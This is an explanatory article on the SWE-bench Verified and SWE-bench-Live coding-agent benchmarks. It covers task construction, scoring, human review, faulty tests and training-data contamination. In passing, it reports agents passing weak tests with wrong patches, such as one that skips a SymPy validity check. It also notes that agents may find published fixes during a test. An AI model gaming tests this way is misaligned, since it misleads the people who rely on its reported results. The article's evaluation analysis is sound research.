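# SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live: testing coding agents on old and new GitHub issues

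## How a GitHub issue becomes a test for a coding agent

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live are benchmarks for coding agents, AI systems that read and change software on their own. Both take their tasks from problems that human programmers have already solved in open-source software, and both mark an agent's work by running tests on the changed code. SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of 500 older tasks, while SWE-bench-Live adds recent ones as they appear.

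The tests are built from material on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A project's repository contains its code and the history of every change to it. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue, a written report that anyone can read and comment on. That person or someone else may then change the code and submit the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and either merge into the code or reject. Because the repository keeps its history, anyone can retrieve the repository snapshot, which is the code exactly as it stood before a given merge.

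The issue can serve as the problem and the snapshot as the code to change. Programmers who fix a bug usually add tests for it too, and those tests can check other solutions. Together, the issue, snapshot and tests make up a task. A patch is a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add, and the patch that the humans merged is the task's gold patch.

### One small task, from issue to verdict

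The task django__django-11099 is short enough to show in full. Its name combines the repository, Django, with the number of the pull request that fixed the problem. Django is a Python framework for building websites. It supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

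When someone picks a username, Django compares it with a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes which strings of characters to allow. In 2019 the pattern was this:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` stands for the start of the string and the `$` for its end. The square brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), and the `+` after them means "one or more of these". The fault is in the `$`. In Python it matches at the end of a string, but it also matches just before a line break at the end, so "joe" followed by an invisible line break gets through. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported this and proposed a replacement built on `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the very start and the very end:

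`\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`

He added that he did not know how to submit a patch officially, but that the change was trivial. (Django keeps its bug reports in its own tracker, so "GitHub issue" is a slightly loose name for this one.)

The maintainers merged a slightly different fix. During review, one of them noticed that the new tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. According to a follow-up comment on the ticket, `^` and `\A` behave identically with the settings Django uses for these patterns, so the fix went back to `^` and changed only the ending. Django's published source code now has `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both places where the old pattern stood, once for ASCII usernames and once for usernames in any alphabet. The gold patch therefore changes two lines.

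For this task, an agent gets only the title and body of the issue and the snapshot of Django from before the fix. It does not get the gold patch, the new tests or the discussion in which the maintainers settled on `^`. However, the gold patch and the tests are in the same public record as the issue. The dataset guide on SWE-bench's website lists the fields of each record: the issue text, the identifier of the snapshot, a creation date, the gold patch (with the note "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem"), the test patch and the names of the tests to run.

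A language model only produces text, so to open a file or run a command it needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a step limit. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, use the Django task as their worked example and describe how two agents handled it. System A began by searching a directory that did not exist. After finding the right file and changing both patterns, it wrote two test scripts that failed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tested the patterns in isolation and worked. It submitted its patch without deleting the three scripts. The log of this two-line repair runs to nearly 99,000 characters. System B compared the old pattern with the new one, changed the same two lines and ran Django's 494 existing tests for user accounts,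 all of which passed.

Both agents wrote Grosse's version, with `\A`, rather than the one the maintainers merged. This shouldn't affect their results, because they are marked on what the code does, not on how closely it resembles the gold patch. The evaluation program applies the agent's patch to the snapshot, puts the humans' updated test file in place and runs the required tests.

Two tests, `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator`, check this fix. Each contains a list of usernames that Django must refuse. In Debian's copy of *test_validators.py* for Django 1.11, the entries include "o'connell" (refused for the apostrophe) and "jean marc" (for the space). Debian's copy for Django 4.2 has one more entry in each list, "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The unrepaired code accepts that string, so both tests fail. With `\Z` in place, Django raises an error and the tests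 pass. Tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass tests.

The same file contains tests that have nothing to do with line breaks. One checks that Django rejects "godzilla" as too common a password, and another that it rejects a seven-character password when the minimum is eight. These are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They are there to catch an agent that fixes one thing but breaks another. However, as Brand and Denain point out, SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the human fix touched, so a patch could break something elsewhere in Django and still pass.

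According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an agent resolves a task only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test succeeds. There is no partial credit, so an agent that repaired the ASCII pattern but not the other would score the same as an agent that did nothing. The patches from System A and System B should both count as resolving the task, despite the stray scripts.

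In the Django task, Grosse's issue includes a working fix. Suggested fixes are not rare in the benchmark. Some researchers treat them as leaks that make it too easy, but Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often contain them. An agent that writes `\A` and `\Z` here may have copied them from the issue, so its success doesn't show whether it had seen the task before. An agent that writes `^` and `\Z` reproduces the gold patch exactly, but this doesn't prove it had seen the task either, since a programmer who likes to change as little as possible would write the same line.

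### From verdicts to a score

An agent's main score is its resolved rate, the share of tasks on which its patch passes all the required tests. Johnson and Helm list 107 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The highest resolved rate among them is 79.2% (396 of 500 tasks), for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 and dated December 2025.

Agents do not behave the same way every time, so a figure needs to come with the number of attempts behind it. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt resolves a task, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts does. Suppose an agent tries each of four tasks five times:

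| Task | Successes in five attempts | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Average | | 45% | 75% |

The same agent, on the same twenty attempts, gets 45% or 75%. Task C makes most of the difference, because one lucky attempt in five earns full marks under pass@5. (For n attempts with c successes, the usual estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For task C, pass@2 comes to 1 − 6/10, or 0.4.)

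Pass@5 also relies on the hidden tests to identify a successful attempt, and people who use an agent at work don't have those tests. Brand and Denain recommend pass@1 from a single run because it is closest to what users of such tools experience. A scaffold can also fall between the two measures by generating several patches, choosing one without seeing the hidden tests, and submitting only that one. The benchmark then receives one answer per task, but producing it takes more compute than a single attempt. In Johnson and Helm's list, the model Skywork-SWE-32B scores 38.0% on its own and 47.0% in an entry labelled as the best of eight.

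Even with one attempt per issue, the scaffold can change the score a lot. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer had reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. A resolved rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and comparing models means little unless they use the same scaffold. The leaderboard on SWE-bench's website now defaults to showing models that were all run in the same deliberately simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

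### The first SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the format in October 2023 with *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. They built the tasks from existing issues and pull requests, so nobody had to write a question or an answer by hand. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors.

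The average task was much bigger than the Django one. The issue text averaged 195 words, the repository 438,000 lines of code, and the gold patch about 33 changed lines.

The best model in the original release, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Its setup was much simpler than a modern agent's. A keyword search picked files that looked relevant, the program pasted them into the prompt, and the model had to write its patch in a single attempt, without being able to explore the repository or run anything. The search was part of the problem, because at one common setting it found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. But even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the humans had edited, it resolved only 4.8%.

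By August 2024 the top agents had reached 20% on the same 2,294 tasks. That month OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, 500 of the original tasks that had passed a review by software developers. Most of the climb from 1.96% in 2023 to 79.2% at the end of 2025 is surely real, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the set alone can change a score considerably. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of Verified, each time with the best scaffold OpenAI had tried.

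### Which came first, the fix or the model?

A model learns from text and code that its developer collected up to some point. The training cutoff is the date after which that training data contains little or nothing. It usually falls months before the developer releases the model, and it is the cutoff, not the release, that limits what the model can have learned in training. Here are the dates for the Django task and an imaginary model:

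| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Issue opened | 2019 |
| Fix merged | 2019 |
| SWE-bench published | October 2023 |
| Model's training cutoff | June 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified published | August 2024 |
| Model released | November 2024 |

This model's developer stopped collecting data two months before SWE-bench Verified was released, but the model may still have seen the fix in training. By then, the fix had been public in Django's repository for five years, and the full SWE-bench, which pairs each issue with its fix, had been public for eight months. A data cutoff before the latest benchmark's release is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen an old task.

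Suppose a user opened a different issue in July 2024 and the maintainers fixed it in August, before the model's release but after its training cutoff. This issue is a post-cutoff task for the model because both the issue and the fix appeared after the cutoff. If the user had opened it in May, the training data might include the bug report without the fix, and Grosse's report shows how much of the fix a bug report can contain. The issue would also not be a post-cutoff task for a successor with a cutoff in 2025, which could have trained on both the report and the fix.

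Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this, pointing out that their collection process could keep supplying new tasks, including issues written after a model was trained. They also compared scores on pull requests from before and after the start of 2023, giving each model the files that the humans had edited. Claude 2 went from 4.87% to 4.23%, and ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer ones. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but they had run it on only a quarter of the tasks. They found the results reassuring overall, but with resolved rates this low, a handful of tasks either way could create or hide a difference.

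SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified became static benchmarks, meaning their tasks stay the same. This lets people check the tasks closely and compare models released years apart, but the tasks also grow older relative to each new model's training cutoff. A live benchmark such as SWE-bench-Live keeps collecting tasks from recent issues, so even a new model can be tested on tasks from after its cutoff. However, two models tested at different times may not have faced the same tasks.

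## What human checking of SWE-bench Verified does and does not guarantee

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified never change, so people could check them by hand once and reuse the result. "Verified" means that three software developers read each task separately, and none of them judged the issue text too vague to work from, judged the tests unfair to correct solutions, or reported another serious problem. It doesn't mean that the tests catch every wrong patch or that the task is new to the model being tested.

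### How the reviewers chose the tasks

OpenAI organised the review because some of the original SWE-bench tasks looked impossible. In scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy`, and asks whether he is missing something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is unused. The warning must match the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing their pull request, which an agent would have to guess.

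The review covered 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the original 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for reviewers. The 93 reviewers were all developers with Python experience. They weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

The form they filled in, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, told them not to read the discussion below the issue or follow any links, since an agent would have neither. They first judged whether an experienced engineer could make a meaningful attempt from the issue text and the code. They then studied the gold patch and the new tests, and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Each answer was a number from 0 to 3, with a written explanation:

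| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but a sensible reading exists | Accept most solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or broad, or aimed at something else |

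The form also asked how long the fix would take and whether there was any other major reason to leave the task out.

OpenAI excluded a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another major problem. OpenAI admits that this strict rule probably excluded good tasks as well. Reviewers flagged the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Many tasks had both problems, and 68.3% were excluded in total. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour, then chose the others at random to reach 500.

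The reviewers often disagreed with each other. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement from OpenAI's published labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and only 0.24 for the issue text (0.21 elsewhere in the paper), while the usual minimum for trusting such labels is about 0.67. They then applied OpenAI's criteria to 840 tasks from another collection, with two reviewers on each, and never reached the minimum either. The disagreement seems to come more from the questions reviewers were asked than from the people OpenAI hired.

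One complaint is enough to remove a task, so when reviewers disagree, the benchmark mostly loses good tasks. But bad ones can still get through. As an invented example, suppose that half of the 1,699 tasks had a serious fault and that each reviewer had a 60% chance of noticing it. All three would miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), leaving about 54 faulty tasks, or a tenth of those that passed.

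### What the 500 tasks are like

All the tasks come from the 12 Python projects in the original benchmark, in very unequal numbers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give the count for each:

| Project | Purpose | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | Software documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 34 | 6.8% |
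| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | Labelled tables of numbers | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | Running tests | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | Finding faults in code | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | Fetching web pages | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | Websites | 1 | 0.2% |

Django and SymPy supply 61% of the tasks, so a resolved rate mostly measures how well an agent works on those two projects and gives very little evidence of how well it would work on Flask.

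According to Brand and Denain, half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest go back about twelve years. None can be newer than October 2023, when the parent benchmark came out. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as requests for new features and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

Most of the fixes are small. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a related benchmark for issues with images, compares the reviewers' time estimates for all the tasks they read with those for the 500 in the final set:

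| Estimated time to fix | 1,699 reviewed tasks | 500 tasks in Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% |

About 377 of the reviewed tasks were estimated to take more than an hour. Only 45 of them, roughly one in eight, are in Verified, even though OpenAI kept as many as it could. Nearly half of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes were included. Larger changes presumably leave more room for vague descriptions and for tests that fit only one solution.

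The review therefore made the benchmark both easier and fairer, and either change could raise scores. To separate the two effects, OpenAI grouped tasks into difficulty bands by estimated length and compared scores within each band. If the review had only removed hard tasks, these scores would have stayed about the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks to compare. So at least some of the jump in GPT-4o's score came from removing unfair tasks.

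The time estimates are rough. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but they show that a task estimated at under 15 minutes can take some engineers much longer. The reviewers based their estimates on an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

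Some reported scores on Verified are based on fewer than the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says its evaluations use the 484 tasks it could validate on its computers. Leaving out the other 16 could change a score by up to about three percentage points.

### Nobody checked what the models had seen

The reviewers' form contains no question about whether an AI model might already know the task. Careful reviewers could tell whether a task was clear by reading it, but they couldn't have told whether a model had seen it, because that depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Training data also differs between models, so a label from 2024 couldn't have covered later ones.

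When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that large models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated, meaning that they had been exposed to the tasks or their solutions before the test. Passing the human review does not rule this out. The Django username task deserved to pass because its issue is clear and its tests fit the issue, but its fix was already years old, so a model could have seen it in training.

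Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, argue that researchers should check the quality of a task's tests separately from whether the model has trained on its solution. A new task can still have poor tests, and improving a task's tests doesn't undo the model's exposure to its solution.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining tasks may have been too hard for the models, or they may have been faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

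They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check things that the issue never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

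The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in Python code. Programmers can add type hints to say what kind of value a variable holds, and the user who filed the issue reports that pyreverse ignores them. For a class with the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

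An agent could fix this in several ways, for example by extending the code that already collects information about each variable. The Pylint developers wrote a new function and called it `get_annotation`. Their updated test file begins by importing it:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

That name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent gives the function another name, or doesn't write a separate function at all, Python stops at this line with an import error. None of the tests in the file run, so the agent fails and its diagrams are never checked.

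The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses a root when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, 0 is a root because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17, but the function doesn't return it.

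A short extra check would fix this. But the merged pull request closed three issues and extended the function to composite moduli, values of p that aren't prime. That takes more work, because there can be more roots when p is composite. For x² and a remainder of 1, there are two roots when p is 7 (1 and 6) but four when p is 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). The task's text comes from only one of the three issues, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue described in the text and then failed the tests for the other two.

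Both tasks had passed the 2024 review, so all three reviewers must have given their tests a 0 or a 1. The Pylint scores are a little surprising, because the form specifically warned reviewers about tests that rely on a new function name.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, which made tasks with unfair tests much more likely to be included. Wu and colleagues also note that the audit helps show what goes wrong, but that an estimate for all 500 tasks would need a representative sample. If OpenAI's engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are badly flawed. The other 362 are probably less flawed, since o3 solved them reliably, but their tests could still reject correct patches that o3 didn't write.

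This is well above an earlier estimate. In 2025 Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved. They inspected 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. Assuming a similar rate among the other unsolved tasks, and then among those that only one or two of the entries had solved, they estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the benchmark. They described their standard as strict, so it is not obvious why OpenAI's rate was so much higher. More people looked at each task in OpenAI's later audit, so someone was more likely to notice a mismatch like the one in Pylint's import line. The two teams may also have applied different standards, since reviewers agree poorly on these questions. OpenAI's minimum seems the better guide because it is based on more tasks and needs no extrapolation.

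If those 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. But a model that had seen the gold patch might know to write `get_annotation`, and OpenAI also tested whether models could recall such details. OpenAI has since run a similar audit on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Weak tests let wrong patches through, which makes scores too high. The 2024 review did little to find them. The form's question about tests covered correct solutions that fail, so a reviewer who noticed that a wrong solution would pass could report this only under "other issues".

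To measure the problem, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took all 877 patches from three agents' SWE-bench Verified runs that had passed the tests: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands. Their paper, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, was accepted for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026.

They began by running all of each project's own tests, not just the ones the benchmark uses. They ignored tests whose results varied from run to run and failures that concerned only coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something. One of CodeStory's patches, for django-13279, dealt with how Django stores session data in an older format. It passed the required tests but didn't work with Django's existing function for reading that format. Counting such patches as failures lowers the three resolved rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

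A project's own tests can also miss differences between patches, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a program that asks a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. For 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), it found a test on which the agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of these.

An issue may leave a detail open, so a different result can still be correct. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

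One of the clear cases is sympy-22714. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points when a certain setting was off. The gold patch corrects the check. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever the setting is off, which removes the error in the issue but also makes SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. An undecided case, matplotlib-25311, concerns saving a figure to a file and loading it again. The agent's patch leaves the loaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the gold patch keeps the canvas available. It is unclear from the issue which behavior the user needs.

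If 22 out of 77 suspicious patches were wrong, then about 74 of all 260 would be. Another 23 patches had failed the developers' tests but had not been flagged by PatchDiff, bringing the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877. On this estimate, the agents' resolved rates were 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract says 6.2). As Wu and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes that the 77 were typical. It also counts every undecided patch as correct, so the real share could be much higher.

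A later attempt did find a higher share. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write additional tests for all 500 tasks, partly by having it invent wrong patches that passed the existing tests and then write tests to catch them. They ran these on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and compared the result with that of UTBoost, an older program for adding tests:

| Method | Passing patches examined | Rejected or estimated wrong |
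|---|---|---|
| All developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and inspection by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | about 11% |
| UTBoost (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The leading agent's score drops from 78.8% to 62.2% with the SWE-ABS tests. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

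How many of the rejected patches are wrong depends on what one thinks the issues require. The task in django-10973 is to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch first converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. The original test uses only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. All 25 fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text. A code reviewer might well ask for the conversion, but the issue doesn't obviously require it. The case for stricter tests is stronger in django-11276, an example from *Probe to Generate* (2026). The tests there check the output of the function that the issue is about, but never run another part of Django that relies on it, so a patch can pass without fixing that part.

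People who add tests also risk making them too narrow, especially if they use the gold patch as a guide. In an Astropy task, GPT-5 wrote a test that required an error message to have one exact wording. The program Yu and colleagues built tries to catch such tests, and it replaced this one with a check for a few key words. But when they checked all 500 tasks by hand, they still found 53 with new tests that fitted only the gold patch, and they rewrote or removed those tests before calculating their results.

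## What counts as contamination, and why older issues are more exposed

The tests for django-14725 require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did add it, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

Reading release notes is not the same as training on the benchmark's answers, but people call both contamination, along with several other things. In the strict sense, only earlier exposure to the tasks or their solutions counts. Newer issues remove only some of the problems that go by the name:

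| Problem | Contamination in the strict sense? | Does a newer issue remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data includes the benchmark file | Yes | Yes, if it is a post-cutoff task |
| The training data includes the fix, through later code, release notes or discussion | Yes | Yes, if it is a post-cutoff task |
| The model knows the repository well | No | No |
| The issue text contains a solution | No | No |
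| The agent finds the published fix during the test | No | No |
| Developers tuned the model or scaffold on similar tasks | Only if they used the benchmark's own tasks | Partly |

### Training on the file or the fix

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) calls training on a benchmark's test questions the worst kind of contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the public web. OpenAI recommends that publishers protect benchmark files with passwords, and that model developers filter out files that contain a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material.

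These precautions wouldn't have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest asking whether a private benchmark would have prevented the exposure. Keeping SWE-bench private wouldn't have prevented it for the username bug, because any copy of Django from after the merge contains the corrected pattern.

Online discussion is another source of contamination. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions about repositories, and some of their answers matched the accepted ones on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow almost word for word. One answer about the Debezium project used the same expression as the accepted answer to read a database field.

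A post-cutoff task avoids all of this, but only until a later model trains on it.

### Knowing the project

A model can know a project well without having seen a particular fix. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) looked for benchmark repositories in The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. Depending on the version, The Stack included ten or eleven of the twelve repositories in SWE-bench Lite (83% to 92%).

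A Django issue filed last month is new, but most of the code around it is older and may be familiar to the model. To test a model on unfamiliar code, a benchmark needs other repositories as well as newer issues.

### Solutions in the issue text

Grosse's bug report included a working fix, and Aleithan (2025), in *SWE-Bench+*, tried to measure how common this is. The thesis revises a 2024 paper of the same name. Three developers compared 251 patches with the gold patches. All 251 came from GPT-4 in the scaffold SWE-agent and had passed the tests of the full SWE-bench:

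| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in the issue or its comments | 57 | 22.7% |
| Hint at the solution there | 27 | 10.8% |
| Wrong, incomplete or misplaced change that passed weak tests | 62 | 24.7% |
| None of these | 105 | 41.8% |

Leaving out all suspicious patches lowered the agent's resolved rate from 12.47% to 4.58% (3.97% in the 2024 paper). Of the 112 patches that passed in SWE-bench Verified, 43 were for issues where the text or comments contained a solution or hint.

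These figures overstate the problem. Aleithan counted solutions in the comments, which SWE-bench's rules don't let agents use, so leaked text could have helped with at most a third of the patches. The 12.47% represents 286 tasks, but Aleithan reviewed only the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. The other 35 account for about 1.5 points of the drop. At least one "incorrect" patch also looks fine. In django-32517, the agent reversed a dictionary's keys and the gold patch reversed the dictionary itself, which produces the same sequence in Python.

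The bigger problem is that leaving out a task assumes the agent would have failed it without the leak. Aleithan tested this with another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, which had resolved 94 issues. The text of 64 of them contained a solution or a hint. When Aleithan deleted those passages and reran the agent, it still resolved 39 of the 64. The other 25 may have depended on the leaked text, though some could have failed by chance or because the deletions also removed descriptions of the expected behavior.

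New issues can contain solutions too. Aleithan collected issues from after October 2023, the tested models' training cutoff, and still had to screen them with a program that looks for leaked solutions, which was 86% accurate. On the remaining tasks, SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 1.99%, half of the 3.97% from the 2024 paper. The two results come from different tasks, so contamination may not explain the drop.

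### Finding the fix, and practising for the test

An agent may also come across the published fix during the test. Using newer issues doesn't prevent this, because nobody can build a task until a fix is public. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check every run.

Developers can also tailor an agent to a benchmark without giving it the answers. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) warn in *SWE-rebench* that developers often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit them to its quirks. Suppose a team tries 50 prompts on the same 500 tasks and keeps the best. Some of the winning prompt's lead will be luck, so its score will be too high even if the model has never seen the tasks. For this reason, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) in *ConStat* count choosing a model or its settings by benchmark score as a source of contamination.

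New tasks remove that lucky fit, but an agent may still have practised the format. Badertdinov and colleagues have also released 21,336 tasks of the same type, from 3,468 repositories, for training agents. An agent that trains on them may get better at new GitHub issues too, which is a real skill, if possibly a narrow one. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on similar material often helped GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, as much as training on the test data itself.

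### Why age matters

Among issues from before a model's training cutoff, older ones are usually more exposed because people have had more time to copy their fixes. Every later release includes the fix, as does every fork (a separate copy of a repository) that keeps up with the original. Tutorials and answers to questions may also include it.

Suppose a project makes two releases a year and 50 other public repositories each keep a copy of every release. After five years, a fix would be in about 500 of those copies (10 releases × 50 repositories), while a fix merged last month might not be in any. Model developers often remove exact duplicates from training data, but near-copies are harder to catch.

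Ramos and colleagues found some evidence for this by measuring how well models could predict the files that contain the fixes in several benchmarks. The oldest model, codegen-multi, has a 2022 training cutoff, before SWE-bench Lite came out, but it still predicted the SWE-bench Lite files better than code from new repositories. They attribute this to the age of the projects, where some fixes date back to 2017.

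The test used whole files, so it can't separate knowledge of a fix from knowledge of the project. The new repositories may also contain less typical code. Newer models with far more training data, such as Llama 3.1, showed smaller differences between old and new code. Extra copies of a fix make a model more likely to remember it, but the fix's age alone doesn't show that the model does.

The fixes in SWE-bench Verified have had years to spread. Badertdinov and colleagues flag a model's result on their benchmark, SWE-rebench, if it includes issues from before the model's release, which is a stricter limit than the training cutoff.

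### How much exposure adds to a score

A model may have seen a task and gained nothing from it, either because it didn't remember the fix or because it would have found one anyway. Score inflation is the part of the resolved rate that exposure added:

score inflation = observed resolved rate − resolved rate of the same model without exposure

Here is an invented example. A model takes a benchmark of 500 tasks and remembers 30% of them. It resolves 90% of those and 60% of the others. Without exposure, it would have resolved 60% of both:

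| Tasks | Number | Resolved | Resolved without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 150 | 135 | 90 |
| Not remembered | 350 | 210 | 210 |
| All | 500 | 345 (69%) | 300 (60%) |

Memorization inflates the score by 9 percentage points. This is much less than the 30% of tasks the model had memorized, because it would have resolved most of them anyway.

Only the "Resolved" column is observable. The 90 in the last column assumes that the remembered tasks are as hard as the rest, but the fixes that people copy most might also be the easy ones. If the model would have resolved 80% of the remembered tasks without exposure, the total would have been 330 (66%) and the inflation only 3 points, with the same observed scores. Comparing remembered tasks with the others therefore doesn't measure inflation unless the comparison accounts for difficulty.

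With a small model, researchers can train one version with the exposure and one without, then compare their scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks, mostly of maths problems. The exposed copy scored 53.3% on average and the clean one 42.5%, an inflation of about 11 points. The inflation ranged from 18 points on one maths competition to none on another. The exposed copy was deliberately trained on the answers, so the figure doesn't carry over to a coding model that has come across some old fixes.

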